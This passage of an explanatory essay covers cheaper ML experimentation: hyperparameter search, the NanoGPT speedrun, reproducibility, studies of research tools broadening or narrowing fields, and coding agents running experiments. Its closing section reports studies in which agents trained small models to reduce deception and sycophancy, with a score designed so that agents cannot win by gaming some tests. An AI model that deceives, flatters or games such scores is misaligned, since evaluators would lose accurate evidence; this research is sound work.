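| 27 | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| 81 | 3.01 | 2.84 |

Successive halving can discard a configuration after one epoch that would have performed best with more training. Configurations with low learning rates often start slowly, so the method can be biased against them.

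If the team waited until epoch 27 before discarding anything, 405 epochs would cover only nine settings, with the best two restarted and run for 81 epochs each. If the team picked the nine at random, it would have an 11 per cent chance of including the slow-starting setting. Hyperband, a related method, splits the budget between several searches, some that discard settings early and some that do so late.

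Tuning that uses less compute can make comparisons fairer as well as faster. Gundersen and colleagues report that researchers often tune their favoured method carefully and the baseline poorly. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of their settings have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of one point. The best of 81 settings would score about 72.4 on average, and the best of three about 70.8. A researcher who tried 81 settings for the new method and three for the old one would, on average, see a gain of 1.6 points due entirely to tuning. With successive halving, a team can search 81 settings for each method in a total of 810 epochs.

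### The NanoGPT speedrun

Sharing a small training task that anyone can use to test ideas also cuts the cost of experiments. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8 per cent on average (the geometric mean). Contributors may change almost anything except the data.

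The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, although the average record cut the time by only about 4 per cent. Some records combined several changes (the twentieth included five), so there were more than 77 changes in total.

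In the latest claim, from October 2026, Brunborg (2026) reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). This self-reported speedup is almost sixfold, more than the 5.4-fold speedup from all the earlier changes since the start of 2025 combined. The method may help large models much less, since they probably learn common sequences of tokens during their far longer training.

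Short runs make careful tests affordable. Losses vary from run to run, so contributors must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that their average loss meets the target. If the average is 3.279 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.002, a contributor needs about 25 runs. At $3 per GPU-hour, these would cost $450 with the 45-minute version and about $14 with the 1.43-minute version.

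Small gains also become easier to find and keep. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post on the records of mid-2025, notes that many of the improvements behind them had not appeared outside the project's code. A change that saves 1 per cent of training time would rarely justify a paper, but the next contributor to a leaderboard can build on it.

METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by 3.0 and inventions by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. This suggests that contributors first used up existing ideas and then had to look further. Software from elsewhere helped them do both. One contributor cut the training time from 7.2 minutes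 to 5.03 by switching to FlexAttention, which made it practical to train on sequences of about 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024.

The leaderboard leaves out failed attempts and measures only part of the time an experiment takes. In early 2025 the organisers banned a compiler option that saved about 3 seconds of timed training but added about 25 minutes of compilation before the clock started. A contributor could have used it to set a record even though it made every experiment take longer overall.

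Other fields have copied the format. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest to pretrain a small version of TabPFN, in which the best time has fallen from 74.32 to 0.92 minutes. The contest requires only one GPU, so more people can take part.

### From small models to large ones

Tests on small models are useful for building large ones only if the results carry over. Settings such as the learning rate often do not carry over unchanged. With an optimiser such as Adam, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit that adds up n weighted inputs can therefore shift its output by about n × the learning rate × the typical input. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate can cause a shift 16 times as large, which may make training unstable.

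Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, corrects for this. It divides the learning rate of the model's inner layers by 16 when the width grows by a factor of 16, and it has matching rules for the initial weights and the other layers. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the inner layers of a model with a width of 4,096 get 0.000625. The number of weights in these layers grows with the square of the width, so the large model has about 256 times as many. If every run uses the same amount of text, 100 trial runs on the small model take about 39 per cent of the computation of one run on the large model.

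These rules help a team tune one design at different widths, but not predict whether the better of two small designs will also be better at a large size. Gundlach and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 by measuring how much various inventions from 2012 to 2023 improved training efficiency. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of the team, most inventions gave about the same gain at every scale, but a few major changes in architecture and training practice gave larger gains as computation increased. METR names the transformer as one example. Another is Chinchilla, a rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from.

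For models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations, the study implies that efficiency improved 155-fold over the period, or 1.58-fold a year. Progress was faster at larger scales. The post estimates a similar yearly rate, 1.61, from the speedrun and the earlier history of GPT-2, the model the speedrun's baseline imitates. But the two estimates differ more over 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover, when the speedrun's rate gives a 6.77-fold gain and the experiments give 2.85-fold.

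The speedrun tests changes at a very small scale. By early 2025 a record run used about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the same rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, or about one ten-millionth as many as Kimi K2.5. Suppose one change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at every scale, while another makes it only 1.02 times as efficient at 10¹⁸ operations, but this factor grows by 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in computation. The first change looks better in the speedrun, but at 10²⁴ operations the second makes training 1.8 times as efficient. A researcher who tests only small models would discard the second change, much as successive halving discards a configuration that improves slowly at first.

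The opposite mistake is to keep a trick that works only on small models. Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, are unlikely to work at scale. He tested the code from October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual number. It matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense for $233, while the baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the time, the small version was more than three times as fast as its own baseline. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to the larger model.

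Developers have used Muon, an optimiser from the speedrun, in frontier-scale models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to METR. Muon adjusts each update to change a weight matrix about equally in every direction. If an update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes both roughly 1. Jordan and his colleagues chose many of its details in an even smaller contest, on classifying tiny images. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT, has also moved many speedrun changes into nanochat, a project that trains somewhat larger models. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that nanochat can now beat GPT-2's score in about three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original training in 2019, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the difference.

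A team can reduce the risk of a large run by first testing a change at three or four model sizes. If the gain shrinks from 8 per cent to 4 and then to 2 as the models get larger, the change is probably not worth using in a large model. If the gain grows, the team has a reason to run a larger test. Testing at several sizes takes more computation than a single small test but far less than a failed large run.

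### Why the same experiment gives different results

Comparisons at any scale can mislead if scores vary for reasons unrelated to what is being compared. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and others in which 16 identical training runs produced accuracies between 9 and 99 per cent. That is an extreme case, but few researchers seem prepared for the problem. When Pham and others surveyed 900 people, 84 per cent did not know or were unsure whether an experiment's implementation can cause such variation.

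Random seeds are one cause of differences between runs, since they determine the initial weights and the order of the data. Results can still differ when the seed is fixed, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between runs. NVIDIA's cuDNN library may also choose a different kernel each time, and the same program with the same seed can give different results on two types of GPU.

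To make results repeatable, researchers can force a program to do everything in a fixed order, though this usually makes it slower. But a repeatable result can still be due to luck. If a new method wins with random seed 1 and loses with seeds 2 to 10, fixing the seed at 1 reproduces the win. Gundersen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much results vary over several runs.

They identify 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions and sort them into six groups. The table gives an example from each group and one way software can help with it.

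| Group | Example | How software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Tuning the new method more than the baseline | Run the same automatic search for both |
| Algorithm | Random initial weights | Repeat each run with several seeds |
| Implementation | A different GPU or library version | Record both with every result |
| Observation | Test examples in the training data | Search for duplicates |
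| Evaluation | Reporting only favourable datasets | Score every model on the whole suite |
| Documentation | Missing steps in data preparation | Save the code and configuration |

Software cannot prevent all these errors. A researcher can still invent a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction, or choose a test that does not answer the question. A tracker may even make the first error easier, because it displays hundreds of results to pick from.

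### When many papers rely on the same code

Shared code removes many accidental differences between papers, but it can also spread one mistake to all of them. A bug in an evaluation suite that lowers every model's score by two points leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that lowers scores only for models with a certain tokeniser makes those models look worse in every paper that uses the suite. Because the papers agree, readers are more likely to believe the false result.

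A standard choice can mislead in the same way even when the software has no bug. Language researchers usually test parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, on a fixed selection of sentences. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study in which scores differed by 2 to 12 per cent between the standard selection and random ones, which suggests that the standard selection favours certain parsers. They also describe researchers copying an earlier experimental design along with its weak baseline, so that a series of papers can report progress without beating a simpler method.

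Errors in documentation can spread too. The documentation of Keras, a popular library for neural networks, named one method for choosing initial weights, while the code used a modified version. Researchers who implemented the documented method in PyTorch could not reproduce the results obtained with Keras.

The speedrun had a bug of this kind. According to METR, its compiled code ignored a setting called `window_size` for months, and contributors did not notice until an AI research system called Station found the error. A tracker would have missed the bug because it would have recorded the value in the configuration file, not the value the program used. Anyone comparing two values of `window_size` would have found no difference and might have concluded that the setting did not matter. A simple check is to give a setting an absurd value and see whether the result changes.

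When people correct shared code, they also have to make old and new results comparable. After the speedrun's organisers changed their timing rules, they reran the record of 2.933 minutes and got 2.997. Otherwise, the rule change alone would have made the next contributor seem 4 seconds slower. Papers that use an evaluation suite should likewise state its version. After a suite is corrected, somebody has to score the older models again, which is possible only if their developers saved the weights or the models' answers.

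Rerunning the original code is the easiest way to repeat an experiment, but it also repeats any bugs. Gundersen and colleagues cite Drummond's argument that a repetition is stronger evidence the more it differs from the original study. A team that writes its own code from the paper's description might expose an error that everyone else has copied, but it has to do much of the coding that shared software was meant to spare it.

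## Whether cheaper research tools broaden research or concentrate it

There are two opposite views of how frameworks, kernels and checkpoints affect research, and both can be true of the same tool. One is that they broaden it, because experiments take less money, time and skill, so more people can try more varied things. The other is that they concentrate it, because shared code saves work only on experiments that fit it. An unsupported idea now takes many times as long to test as a supported one, which draws people towards whatever the tools support.

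### How a cheap experiment changes the choice

Suppose a team has 220 working days and each experiment takes 11. A new framework cuts this to two days for the ideas it supports, while the rest still take 11. The table shows the value of three kinds of idea and the time each takes, both measured in days of work.

| Idea | Value | Cost before | Value per day before | Cost after | Value per day after |
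|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, unsupported | 20 | 11 | 1.8 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Solid, supported | 12 | 11 | 1.1 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Modest, supported | 5 | 11 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The framework has widened the range of feasible experiments, because modest ideas used to take more work than they were worth. Bold ideas are as feasible as before, but even a modest idea now gives a better return per day than a bold one. If the team has 110 or more supported ideas, it will spend all its time on them and test no bold ideas, although it used to test 20.

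The effect weakens as supported ideas run out. If the team starts with 60 supported ideas, it finishes them after 120 days and has time for nine bold ideas, compared with 18 if it starts with ten. The NanoGPT speedrun followed a similar pattern, with inventions becoming more common in the later records.

The framework also affects newcomers and experts differently. A newcomer who could never have written the code can now run new experiments and gives up nothing, but an expert who could have written it may turn away from harder ideas. Evidence about one group therefore doesn't show how the framework affects the whole field.

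### Microsoft's Kinect

A sudden, unexpected fall in the cost of one kind of research is close to a controlled experiment, because researchers cannot have planned for it. Microsoft accidentally caused one on 4 November 2010, when it launched the Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Within about a week, a Spanish student had written a free driver that connected the device to ordinary computers. Motion-sensing researchers had previously used depth cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 or inferred depth from flat images, and either way they had to write much of the software themselves. The Kinect supplied three-dimensional data that a novice could use.

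Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the publication database of the IEEE, a large engineering association, to compare researchers' work in the four years before the launch with their work in the four years after. Their sample had 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 outsiders, who first did so afterwards. They matched each group with other researchers who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics before the launch.

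Outsiders' output rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their comparison group's fell from 1.09 to 1.02. The ratio of outsiders' output to the comparison group's therefore rose by about two-thirds. Furman and Teodoridis estimate this relative gain at 65 per cent after adjusting for career length and general trends.

To measure range, they used a program that sorts each year's abstracts into about 50 topics by which words tend to occur together. They then counted the topics each researcher covered and measured how much each person's topics had changed since the previous year. The table shows the gains relative to the comparison groups.

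| Measure, per year | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Different topics | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| New topics, weighted by distance from old ones | 7% | 66% | 22% |
| New co-authors | 5% | 59% | 30% |

Outsiders published more papers, and on more topics, even excluding their motion-sensing papers, so they apparently did not give up other work to use the new device. One researcher who had studied sound waves began using sound and video together to detect seizures in infants. The gains in output are similar when papers are weighted by citations, so the extra papers do not seem to have been worse.

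However, the figures for outsiders are probably too high. A person counts as an outsider only after publishing on motion sensing, and prolific people are more likely to publish on any given subject. If every paper had a 2 per cent chance of involving motion sensing, someone who wrote 20 papers after the launch would have a 33 per cent chance of joining the group, compared with 10 per cent for someone who wrote five. The group would therefore be unusually productive even if the Kinect had no effect. Matching on earlier records cannot remove this bias, because it comes from how much people published after the launch.

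Insiders' gains were smaller but in the same direction, and they are more reliable because insiders qualified before the launch. The insiders who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their work the most. This is evidence against the fear that automating specialists' work leaves them with less to do.

The Kinect reduced the price of equipment as well as the amount of coding required. Furman and Teodoridis think the reduction in coding mattered more, but they concede that the low price may have attracted outsiders who would never have bought an older camera.

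The study also contains a sign of concentration. In 2010, about 1 per cent of authors new to the database had a motion-sensing paper in their first year, and by 2014 the share was 2.5 per cent. More people had gained access to motion sensing, and newcomers as a group had shifted towards the topic with the new tool.

### Engineered mice

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) studied a change that made existing research tools easier to obtain. Biologists engineer mice to study human diseases. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two of the methods: Cre-lox, which switches a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and the Oncomouse method, which inserts cancer-causing genes. Scientists who wanted to share mice made with either method had to sign a licence, pay a fee, report to DuPont every year and give it rights over any commercial applications.

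Many academics objected. In July 1998, DuPont reached an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that let researchers at non-profit institutions use Cre-lox mice under a simple, free licence. A similar agreement for Oncomice followed a year later. The Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier of research mice, could then distribute both kinds.

Each engineered mouse has an article that first described it. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 of these articles, about a tenth of which described mice covered by the agreements. They compared how citations to the two groups changed, because a rise for the affected articles but not for similar ones would make easier access the likely cause.

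Citations to the affected articles rose relative to the others, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited them before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and had more keywords that no earlier paper citing the same mouse had used. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows this for articles from 1992 to 1994. New keywords became rarer over time for most of them but multiplied for the Cre-lox and Oncomouse articles once access improved. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, also found that improved access did not lead scientists to create fewer new mice.

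This design avoids the main weakness of the Kinect study because an article's place in the affected group depended on a method its authors had used years earlier, not on who later cited it. The measures are less direct, though. A paper can cite an article about a mouse without using the mouse, and part of the rise in new keywords may reflect the larger number of citing papers.

The effects also depended on which barrier each agreement removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and after their agreement, articles about them gained citations mainly in basic research journals. The Jackson Laboratory had already offered Oncomice in defiance of DuPont's terms, so the Oncomouse agreement mostly removed a legal risk for people developing applications. Articles about Oncomice gained citations in applied journals as well.

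Murray and colleagues use a simple model to explain why academics in particular might branch out. A company researcher has to take the practical route to a product, while an academic can take whichever route seems more interesting. If the practical route succeeds half the time and academics prefer it 60 per cent of the time, a company researcher advances the project in 50 per cent of cases and an academic in 30 per cent. The 40 per cent of academic attempts that take the other route don't advance the project, but some of them start new lines of research. Easier access should therefore add more variety in universities than in companies.

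### From cameras and mice to frameworks

An engineered mouse resembles an open checkpoint in that making either takes rare skills, but once somebody shares it, others can use it to start experiments. If the model of Murray and colleagues also applies to machine learning, open checkpoints should broaden academic research more than company research. Habibi's study of LLaMA's release is loosely consistent with this, since academics accounted for most of the extra activity, but it counted code contributions rather than research topics.

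The Kinect is closer to a framework, because both replaced code that laboratories had written for themselves and opened a subject to people who could not have written that code. The Kinect study also covers computer science and electrical engineering, which are close to machine learning. But the Kinect supplied data that researchers could use in other work, such as robotics, while machine learning researchers often want to change the parts that a framework supplies. A ready-made tool may help less with those changes.

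The effect of a framework's release would be harder to measure in the same way. PyTorch followed several similar libraries, so its release was not much of a surprise. Within a few years, most of the field used some framework, which left few similar researchers without one to serve as a comparison group.

A better approach might be to study software features that arrive at different times for different methods. FlexAttention, for example, suddenly made many variants of attention fast but left out linear attention. If papers on the supported variants and papers on linear attention had followed similar trends before the release, and the supported variants then became relatively more common, that would be evidence that the software caused the shift. The same data could show whether work on linear attention shrank or only grew more slowly.

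### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that tools concentrate research. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks need. All the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on GPUs, which engineers had designed for graphics, and deeper networks became practical. Hooker compares a 2012 Google paper, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, with a paper from a year later that used two cores and four GPUs for the same task.

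Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to the logical rules that symbolic AI uses to represent knowledge. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker argues that this difference contributed to the long popularity of symbolic AI.

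Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it makes money only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that are already popular. She cites capsule networks, which ran badly on GPUs, as an early warning.

### Could anyone know that a neglected idea was good?

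Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks look like a neglected good idea because they eventually succeeded. Histories of how hardware shaped research rarely mention ideas that got suitable hardware and still failed, and ideas that never got suitable hardware have no result to report. A handful of successes therefore cannot show how often tools hold back good ideas.

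Neural networks succeeded for more than one reason. Between the 1980s and 2012, researchers gained much larger datasets and better training methods as well as faster hardware. A network from 1989 might have done poorly on a modern GPU if it had been trained only on data from 1989.

A fair test of two ideas would give them equally good software. Researchers can approximate this by comparing the ideas after the same number of arithmetic operations instead of the same number of hours, so that a slow kernel does not count against the newer idea. But this method can hide a real disadvantage, because an idea that needs irregular access to memory may be slow on any chip that engineers could build.

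Years of tuning are harder to correct for. Suppose researchers have made fifty improvements to the standard method, each raising its efficiency by 2 per cent. Compounded, these make it 2.7 times as efficient as the original. A new rival 1.5 times as efficient as the original would be little more than half as efficient as the current version. Researchers might discard it, although with the same amount of tuning it could have outperformed the standard method.

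Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that once a method becomes popular, people adapt and tune it, which improves its results further. They suggest asking how much progress the same effort would have produced with a different class of models.

Whether an idea looks neglected or rightly abandoned can also depend on which tasks researchers use to test it. SuperGLUE, a widely used set of language tests, averages scores from eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on different selections of these tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in the order of the top three models.

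This makes Hooker's claim hard to test with history alone, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. A more direct test would be to pick neglected ideas at random, write good kernels for them and tune them as carefully as the standard method. The choice has to be random because enthusiasts would pick their favourites. If several of the ideas then caught up with the standard method, tools had probably held them back. Coding agents that write kernels make such a test more practical than it was in 2020.

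### What language researchers said

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers about how their field had changed during their careers. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each.

The researchers described much lower barriers to research. One recalled spending about 90 per cent of the time reimplementing other people's papers. With shared code, new students could start work in a few weeks instead of six months, and some reached state-of-the-art results within an hour of starting on a problem. Students with no background in computer science could build language applications by writing prompts. Many researchers also said better tools had let them take on larger projects.

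They also said the field was converging on the same tools. As one researcher put it, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, by analogy with Hooker's term. They compare a successful tool to a hidden form of funding, which lets a group do work that would otherwise be impossible but makes anything the tool does not support harder by comparison. In the earlier example, this funding goes to the modest idea rather than the bold one.

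Python shows how strongly existing libraries can draw researchers to a language. Several mid-career researchers complained about Python's speed or memory use, and one called it "a horrible language". Even its harshest critics used it for most of their research, because other languages lacked well-supported libraries for their field. Each new library they write in Python gives other researchers another reason to use it.

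To check these accounts, Gururaja and colleagues counted mentions of software in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers. Libraries rose and fell in popularity, but each dominant library peaked higher than the last. Citations also became more concentrated. Only three papers had ever been cited by at least 20 per cent of a single year's papers. In 2019, 21 per cent cited GloVe, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. In 2021, 27 per cent cited the paper that introduced the transformer and 46.7 per cent cited BERT.

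Many papers cite BERT only as background. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only papers that used or studied BERT or two of its variants, and found that they made up about 3 per cent of NeurIPS papers that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NeurIPS covers all of machine learning, but they show how much a measure of concentration depends on what people count.

The team interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field and found some of them through other participants' recommendations. Most worked at Western institutions. Someone who left the field because no software supported their idea would probably not have taken part, so the interviews may understate the harm from convergence. They may also understate the benefits of easier tools, since they include few of the newcomers who gain most from them.

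The number of authors rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, which suggests that more people have gained access. Better tools probably contributed, but growing commercial interest in language technology would have attracted many of these people anyway.

### Measuring the variety of a field

A field can gain authors while its research becomes less varied, so researchers also measure how papers are spread across topics. One common measure is the effective number of topics, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each topic's share of papers. If ten topics each have a tenth of the papers, the effective number is 10. It falls towards 1 as papers concentrate on a single topic.

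Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year on a topic of their own. A new tool makes one of these topics much easier, and all ten write a second paper on it. Of the 20 papers, 11 are now on the easy topic and one is on each of the other nine:

effective number = 1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.1.

By this measure, the field has lost more than two-thirds of its variety. Yet nine of the ten researchers now work on two topics instead of one, and every topic has at least as many papers as before. The field has become more concentrated even though most of its researchers have broadened their work. Finding out whether the easy topic displaced the others requires checking whether the number of papers on those topics fell.

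The same distinction matters for the finding by Hao and others that scientists who adopted AI published more while the volume of topics under study shrank by almost 5 per cent. A measure of volume treats papers as points in a space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and estimates how much of the space they cover. It avoids fixed categories, but a 5 per cent reduction is hard to translate into particular subjects that people stopped studying. AI may also have drawn scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, whether or not it made other subjects harder to study. The result concerns natural scientists who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about tools for machine learning research.

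Klinger and co-authors have asked whether AI research is narrowing. The answer depends partly on how finely one divides the research. Suppose 80 of 100 papers use deep learning, spread evenly over eight problems, and the other 20 are split equally between two older methods. The effective number of methods is 1.5. If each of the eight deep learning problems counts as a separate topic, the effective number of topics is 10. The first figure is more useful for judging whether the field depends too much on one method, and the second for judging the range of problems it studies.

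Measures also give conflicting results in real data. In the Kinect study, when the program sorted abstracts by topic, the outsiders' comparison group covered 7 per cent more topics a year after the launch, counting repeats. A measure based on the IEEE's fixed categories fell by 19 per cent for the same people. Furman and Teodoridis suggest that subjects may have been splitting into finer topics, which fixed categories cannot capture.

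### Other reasons to converge

Even if every measure showed that machine learning research had narrowed, tools would be only one possible cause. Another possible cause is that one method works best. If transformers outperformed other methods on most tasks, researchers would choose them even with equally good software for every method.

Popularity can also lead to better tools, because developers write kernels for the methods people already use. FlashAttention came out five years after the transformer, so it cannot explain the architecture's early success, but it may have made catching up harder for rival architectures. The transformer may also have had an advantage from the start, since it relies heavily on matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. In that case merit and luck are hard to separate, because running fast on the available chips is part of what makes a method work well.

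Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought reviewers cared too much about higher scores on standard benchmarks. One said that work that departs from the current approach gets bad reviews. Researchers who expect this have another reason to choose the standard method, even when the software for an alternative is just as good.

Some of the narrowing may be temporary. The interviewees described a cycle in which a breakthrough leads to a wave of papers that apply it to one task after another. Once the obvious applications run out, researchers study the method's weaknesses and look for alternatives. The team in the earlier example does the same when it returns to bold ideas after testing the supported ones. However, several interviewees felt the current cycle had concentrated the field more than earlier ones.

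*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) gives another reason why variety might recover. It argues that generative AI makes work within each field more alike, which makes it easier to move ideas between fields. In this theory, variety falls at first and later rises, but only if people build on the AI's output instead of treating it as a finished answer. The paper is about generative AI and has no data on research software, but a shared framework could have a similar effect. When vision and language researchers both use PyTorch, each group can try the other's layers with little extra work. They may use fewer kinds of layer overall but combine them in more ways.

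Researchers could separate some of these explanations by tracking a transformer rival's share of new papers after it gets a good kernel. That share should rise if software was holding the rival back, especially among groups without anyone who can write kernels, but it should hardly change if the transformer leads because it works better even with equal software.

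## What AI coding agents can do in a machine learning experiment

Frameworks, kernels and checkpoints save work only on experiments that fit them. A coding agent can write the missing code, including kernels that no library supplies, so it could help with almost any experiment a researcher can describe. An agent combines a language model with a program that runs the model's commands on a computer. After each command, the program returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command.

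### The agent's loop

Suppose a researcher wants to test a loss from a new paper in an existing code base. The agent reads the paper, finds where the training program computes its loss and edits that part. It then trains the model for a few steps and, if the program crashes, reads the error message and changes the code. Once the short test works, the agent launches the full run, checks the logs during training and restarts the job if the hardware fails. Finally, it compares the scores with those of the old loss and proposes another run.

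| Step | Cost it reduces | What people still have to do or pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and the code | Coding | Describe the idea precisely |
| Write and debug the change | Coding | Check that the code matches the idea |
| Launch and watch the run | Running, by losing fewer hours to crashes | The GPU time |
| Compare the scores | Interpreting | Decide whether the comparison is fair |
| Propose the next run | Idle time between experiments | Decide whether the run is worth its GPU time |

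Agents help most when the code is tedious to write but easy to check. One such task is porting a method from JAX to PyTorch. With the same weights and inputs, both versions should give almost the same outputs, so the agent can test its own translation. Similarly, an agent reproducing a baseline can compare its result with the published score.

Coding agents also make larger ablation studies feasible. An ablation removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. A method with six optional parts has 2⁶ = 64 versions. If each takes half a day to code by hand and 20 minutes to train, the full set takes 32 days of coding but only 21 hours of GPU time. An agent that writes each version in minutes lets a team test all 64 within three days.

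Long projects are harder for coding agents because they produce more text than a model can take in at once. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes agents that lost track of earlier decisions and chose new training settings partway through a project. The remedy was to keep the settings in a configuration file and mention that file in every prompt.

Researchers have tested parts of this loop for several years. CORE-Bench, from 2024, gives an agent the code and data from published papers and tests whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later. More recent tests require agents to find something new.

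### Tests with a fixed score

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model and must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. They can still be used to compare the models with each other and with a person, since all of them start from the same code.

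In another project, Anthropic asked agents to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

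*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader contest in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to use.

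The score combined three to five tests of the behaviour. For each test, the program calculated

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean of the shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.29, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary average. If a method fails to improve one of the tests, its total is zero, so an agent cannot win by doing well on the others.

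For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents cost about $130 over that time, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

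The contest favoured the agents because they could see their results and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea once. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it on average. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

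But luck cannot explain all of the agents' gains. For every behaviour, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The best set raised that model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Anthropic staff took part in this study of the company's own models, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat it.

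### Questions without a fixed score

Much research has no score that an agent can improve with each run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The two papers' authors graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

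AI coding agents worked on two research questions. One was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of GPU time.

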